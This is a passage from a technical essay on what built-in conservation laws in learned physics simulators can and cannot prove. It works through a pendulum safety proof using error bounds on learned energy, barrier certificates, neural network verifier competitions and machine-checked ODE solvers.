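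This objection is much weaker for momentum and rotations. Their formulas are known before training, so the developer builds in the real law rather than a learned substitute. If the masses are right, an antisymmetric network conserves the actual total momentum of its predicted particles. A proof of momentum conservation or equivariance therefore establishes more about physical quantities than a proof that learned energy is conserved.

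All of these proofs assume that the law applies to the system. A large violation is easy to notice because the network fits its training data poorly, as Hamiltonian networks did on the simulated robots of Gruver and colleagues, but weak friction is harder to detect.

A false assumption can still support a valid safety claim. A model that ignores friction but has the right energy function overestimates how fast a passive mass can move, so an upper bound on speed proved with the model also holds for the real mass. But the same model could lead a developer to wrongly certify that a trolley will coast clear of a level crossing. The developer has to check for each safety claim whether the error is on the safe side, because that depends on the specification.

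Even perfect laws of motion would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, toxicity depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics alone. Someone has to measure those facts or infer them from data.

### Which checks support which claims

Much of the disagreement about whether built-in constraints count as verification comes from confusing three claims: that a property has been proved to hold for all of the model's inputs, that it has been tested on samples of the model's behaviour, and that it is true of the world.

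| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from the architecture | The model's equations obey the law for all inputs and weights | Whether the real system obeys the law, and whether the predictions are accurate |
| Violations measured on rollouts | The trained program obeys the law on those rollouts | Other inputs, and errors that break no law |
| Comparison with new recordings | Predictions are accurate in the recorded conditions | Other conditions and longer rollouts |
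| Energy or momentum computed from real measurements | The real system obeys the law to within measurement error | Everything about the network |

Tests on rollouts are useful even if the architecture guarantees the law, because rounding and finite time steps can still cause violations. The case for building in a law depends on the last row, which doesn't involve the network, or on physical theory that other experiments have already confirmed.

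By these definitions, an architectural constraint counts as verification of a narrow specification. Calling it partial verification of the simulator is misleading if it suggests that a known fraction of the work is done. The remaining errors may be as likely and as harmful as before, and a proof of conservation can't be used to measure them.

Conservation by construction rules out some of the ways a model can be wrong, but it does not give an upper limit on the probability of an error at each step. A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows why that limit matters. If a plan is provably safe according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, ε = 0.001 guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety, and guaranteeing 99 per cent requires ε to be about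 0.00001. Showing by testing alone that ε is that small, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error.

A conservation law can support a claim about the world more directly if the developer uses the law itself as a cautious world model. This model allows every next state with the same energy and momentum as the current one, rather than predicting a single state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly, with a model that specifies a set of possible actions and a verifier that has to check all of them. If the conservation law holds for the real system and the formula for the conserved quantity is right, the real next state is always among those the law allows, so the model is a sound but very coarse abstraction. It is enough to prove the speed limit for the mass on the spring, and it needs no neural network.

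A model constrained only by energy conservation allows a mass to jump between any two states of equal energy, so it cannot predict when the mass will arrive anywhere. A learned simulator can make that prediction because it chooses one state, but that state may not be the one that actually occurs. A safety claim about position or timing therefore relies on the network's accuracy, which the built-in law does not prove.

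## What must be added to reach a safety guarantee?

A learned energy can support a safety claim about a real system if someone proves a bound on how far it can be from the true energy. A frictionless pendulum is simple enough to show the whole proof.

### A pendulum that must not pass 90 degrees

Let q be the pendulum's angle from its lowest point and p its momentum, with the mass, the length and the strength of gravity all set to 1. The true energy is H = p²/2 + 1 − cos q, but suppose that a developer has only a network's learned energy Ĥ. The pendulum starts between −90 and 90 degrees, at rest or already moving, and must not pass either limit. The developer has proved two facts:

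- Ĥ is at least m = 1.00 at both limits, whatever the momentum.
- |Ĥ − H| is at most ε = 0.05 at the start and at every state on either limit.

Every start with Ĥ below m − 2ε = 0.90 is then safe, for the following reasons.

1. At the start, H ≤ Ĥ + ε < 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95.
2. The real pendulum conserves H, so H stays below 0.95.
3. At either limit, H ≥ Ĥ − ε ≥ 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95.
4. The angle changes continuously, so the pendulum cannot pass a limit without being exactly on it at some moment. Its energy would then have to be below 0.95 and at least 0.95, which is impossible.

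The margin is 2ε because Ĥ could be 0.05 too low at the start and 0.05 too high at the limit. The margin excludes some safe starts. Even if Ĥ were exactly right, the proof would still cover only releases from rest up to 84 degrees, although every release from rest below 90 degrees is safe.

### What the proof relies on

The proof relies on the real pendulum conserving its true energy and on the error bound ε. It doesn't use the Hamiltonian network's conservation of Ĥ or require running the simulator. A hand-fitted polynomial would work just as well if it met the same two conditions. The network supplies only a candidate certificate, a function that can show a system is safe once someone has proved the required facts about it. This is still a modest advantage of the Hamiltonian design, since a network that outputs rates of change directly doesn't provide such a function.

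Without ε, the developer could prove only that the simulated pendulum stays within the limits, not that the real one does.

The proof also works for a real pendulum with friction, even though a Hamiltonian network cannot predict its motion correctly. Friction makes H fall instead of staying constant, so H still never reaches 0.95.

An external push breaks the argument because it can raise H. A steady torque of 0.7 drives this pendulum past the limit from rest at the bottom, even though gravity's torque peaks at 1. Between the lowest point and 90 degrees, the steady torque supplies 0.7 × π/2 ≈ 1.10 units of energy, and lifting the mass that far takes only 1.00. If the developer can prove that all pushes together never supply more than W units of energy, the starting condition becomes Ĥ < m − 2ε − W.

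*Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar energy budget to a port-Hamiltonian network. Its learned energy grows without limit in every direction, so the states below any given energy lie in a bounded region. Inputs that meet a further condition are too weak to push the learned trajectory across a chosen energy boundary. This result covers only the learned trajectory, so applying it to a real machine would still require a bound on the model's error.

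*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) addresses safety when the energy is learned from data but the friction, the inputs and the connections between components are known. This limits the uncertainty to a few scalar energy functions rather than the whole law of motion. A Bayesian guarantee also depends on the assumptions made about those functions.

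A search found no work that formally verifies a trained Hamiltonian network, though these two papers came closest. The search did not cover Lagrangian or equivariant networks.

### A bound on the slope

In practice ε is awkward to bound. Training fits only the slopes of Ĥ, so Ĥ can differ from H by any constant. This constant doesn't affect the motion, and a bound on the slopes removes it from the proof.

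Let E = Ĥ − H, let x₀ be the starting state and let x₁ be any state on a limit. Suppose that both lie in a convex region of diameter L, and that the gradient of E is never longer than δ there. In a convex region, the straight line from x₀ to x₁ stays inside and is at most L long, so E changes by at most δL along it. Therefore

H(x₁) − H(x₀) = Ĥ(x₁) − Ĥ(x₀) − [E(x₁) − E(x₀)] ≥ m − Ĥ(x₀) − δL.

If Ĥ(x₀) is below m − δL, where the margin δL replaces the earlier 2ε, the right-hand side is positive. Every state on the limit then has more true energy than the starting state, so the pendulum cannot reach the limit.

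The momentum at an angle limit could be anything, but the region has to be bounded because no ordinary ReLU or tanh network can match H at all momenta. The p²/2 term eventually outgrows the network's output. The developer can use a box of all angles between the limits and all momenta between −1.5 and 1.5. The state can leave the box only through an edge, so m becomes the minimum of Ĥ over all four edges. H is at least 1.125 on the two edges where the momentum is ±1.5, so these edges need not lower m if the network is accurate.

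The diagonal of this box is √(π² + 3²) ≈ 4.34. To keep the margin at 0.10, δ can be at most 0.023. The matrix J in Hamilton's equations doesn't change lengths, so δ is also the largest error in the predicted rates of change. The network would have to predict these rates to within 0.023 at every state in the box, where their true size reaches 1.8.

Finite data alone cannot supply δ. Even if the network matches every measurement perfectly, a small magnet beside the pendulum's path could create a narrow, steep bump in the true energy between two measured angles, and the measurements would miss it. A larger random sample doesn't solve this. If 3,000 randomly chosen states show no error above 0.023, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of states have a larger error, but those errors could be any size.

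To get from data to δ, the developer has to assume a limit on how fast the gradient of E can change. If it changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every state in the box is within a distance r of a measurement, then

δ ≤ largest measured error + Kr.

The developer can calculate the network's contribution to K from its weights, but must get the real system's contribution from physics. The number of measurements also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) estimates that checking a unit cube in d dimensions to a precision c takes about (K/c)^d grid points. With K/c = 100, that is 10,000 points for a single pendulum (two phase-space dimensions) and 10²⁴ for a chain of six (12 dimensions).

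### Barrier certificates and differential invariants

The pendulum proof is an example of a general method. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and that the motion cannot carry from one side to the other. Henzinger and colleagues give three conditions:

- B ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B < 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B ≥ 0, dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so B may fall while it is positive but not once it reaches zero.

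For pendulum starts with Ĥ at most 0.89, the function B = 0.94 − H meets all three conditions. It is at least 0 at the start, at most −0.01 on the limits, and constant along the motion. With friction, it can only rise. The developer doesn't need a formula for H, because the bounds on Ĥ establish the first two conditions. Replacing H with Ĥ in B would usually violate the third, since the real pendulum doesn't follow the contours of Ĥ exactly.

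A differential invariant is a property that the equations of motion preserve. A prover can check it by differentiating, without solving the equations. For the pendulum, dH/dt = p·(−sin q) + (sin q)·p = 0, so H always equals its starting value, even though the angle has no simple formula.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) combines this kind of reasoning with neural networks. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that interact with systems governed by differential equations. In one example, a car must not hit the car in front. An engineer proves that a broad set of accelerations is safe, using a property that stays true however long the trip lasts. The method uses this proof to derive a condition on the network that controls the car, and a separate program checks the condition for every state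 that the proof covers. If the network passes, the proof applies to it without a time limit. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the method proved some scenarios safe and identified the unsafe regions in others. In this work, the network only chooses actions, and people wrote the equations for the physics.

Abate (2025) explains in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that engineers have long built stability certificates by hand as energy functions. Abate trains a network on samples of the motion, then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas, to look for a state that violates the certificate's conditions. Henzinger and colleagues describe adding that state to the training data and repeating the process until the solver finds no violation or time runs out. Samples are enough to propose a certificate,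 but the solver needs the full equations of motion to confirm it. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise treats trained certificates as good candidates without guarantees. Its checking algorithm never approves a false certificate, but it may fail to find a valid one.

Sometimes the equations are learned as well. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) fits a network to samples of the dynamics, then trains and verifies a certificate. The proof applies to the learned dynamics, so a claim about the real system still needs an error bound like δ.

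Scale is also a problem. Teuber and colleagues write that for continuous-time systems, nobody had verified learned barrier certificates beyond simple linear control functions. Henzinger and colleagues run the check during operation, and only on the region the system could enter in the next few moments, instead of on the whole state space. For a single known trajectory, about K/c grid points are enough, whatever the dimension. Their monitor, which they tried on a simulated satellite rendezvous, can warn before the system reaches a region where the certificate fails. But it can't guarantee in advance that no warning will occur, and it relies on a correct bound on where the real system can go next.

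### Bounding a network over a region

Finding m means bounding a network's output over infinitely many inputs. Neural network verifiers do this by computing with whole sets of inputs. For example, one network computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Its output is exactly 1 for every x between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval propagation, tracks only the range of each term. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the output between 0 and 2, which is correct but loose. Splitting the input range into two halves tightens the bounds to 0.5 and 1.5, and splitting it into 20 equal pieces tightens them to 0.95 and 1.05.

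*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes the same trade-off for larger networks. Exact answers for ReLU networks often take too long to compute. Faster methods replace each nonlinear function with simpler bounds, which become looser as the input region grows. Splitting the region tightens the bounds, but dividing each dimension into 20 gives 400 pieces for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and 64 million for a system with six.

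In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compared seven verifiers on networks of very different sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Small changes to selected images |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | A whole square |
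| cersyve, safety certificates for control | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone with learned dynamics | 275 | 6 | Rings around the resting state |

The competition set these sizes, and the tools did not necessarily solve every problem. But the sizes do show that the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. The image network is huge, but its tests cover only inputs close to individual images, and the large lattice networks have only two inputs and many weights equal to zero. The networks for safety certificates, which have to hold everywhere, were tiny. A molecular simulator is far outside this range. The network in which Liu and colleagues found energy jumps had 60 million parameters, and every atom adds three coordinates to its input.

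The verifiers can also be wrong. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition without a recorded error. Across the other tools, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 wrong or unsupported answers when they applied the specifications exactly, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in checking counterexamples. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim sound proofs, accounts for most of both totals. The tolerance was meant to deal with rounding, which could make the same input violate a specification on one computer and satisfy it on another.

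A tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 rules therefore let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the specification with no tolerance applied. The competition also introduced a specification format that supports nonlinear operations and several networks at once. The older format could not express properties that apply the same network twice, such as equivariance, which compares the outputs for an input and its rotated copy.

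Bounding ε or δ is harder than bounding m because the verifier also needs the true energy H. If the developer knows the formula for H, the verifier can compare it with Ĥ throughout the box. But the developer could then use H in the safety proof instead of the network. A learned energy is useful mainly when the formula is unknown or takes too long to compute, and in those cases its error is hardest to bound.

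### Claims about position and time

The pendulum proof has no time limit because it never follows the trajectory. A claim that the pendulum will be back at its lowest point at a certain moment does require following it. The same δ then gives a much weaker guarantee. Let d be the distance between the predicted and the true state. It grows at a rate of at most Kd + δ, where K now limits how fast the true rates of change vary from state to state. If the prediction starts from the true state, this gives

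d ≤ (δ/K)(e^(Kt) − 1).

For the pendulum, K = 1. A δ of 0.023 is small enough for the energy proof, but the error bound grows to 0.44 after three units of time, which is about half an oscillation.

Developers can certify a physics-informed network, which outputs the state as a function of time, in the same way. Let ρ be its largest departure from the known equations of motion over the whole time interval. Replacing δ with ρ in the formula gives a bound on the network's error that does not require the true solution. If the starting state is fixed, time is the only input, so the verifier has to check only one dimension. But ρ must also cover the times between training points, and the bound grows quickly. With ρ = 0.001, the bound on the pendulum's error is 0.15 after 5 units of time but 22 after 10, which is too large to be useful. The method also requires the correct equations, so developers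 who have to learn the dynamics from data cannot use it.

Even with the right equations, a program introduces errors through finite steps, rounding and bugs. Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved a bound that covers all of these for a short C program. It applies the leapfrog method to the frictionless spring, taking 1,000 steps of 1/32 in single precision from q = 1 and p = 0. Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, confirmed each part:

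1. The C program performs exactly the intended floating-point operations.
2. Rounding adds an error of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per step.
3. The finite step size adds at most h³, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, per step.
4. Each step stretches existing errors by a factor of at most 1.000004.

Adding these up gives a total error of at most 0.0308 after about five oscillations, almost all of it from the finite step size. The bound is cautious, since leapfrog's known frequency error implies an actual error of about 0.0013, more than 20 times smaller. Energy conservation also helped in this proof because it keeps the true state on a circle, which let Kellison and Appel use the same limit on the step-size error at every step.

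They write that reusing the proof for another equation or integrator would take substantial effort, although much of the work could be automated. Machine-checked methods can also handle harder systems. In *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, Immler (2018) used a solver verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to certify the computations behind a proof that the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example, is chaotic.

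The proof for a machine-checked integrator covers only the numerical solution of the equations it receives. If those equations come from Ĥ, the integrator computes the learned system's motion to a proven accuracy. Relating that motion to the real system's still requires adding the error bound from δ.
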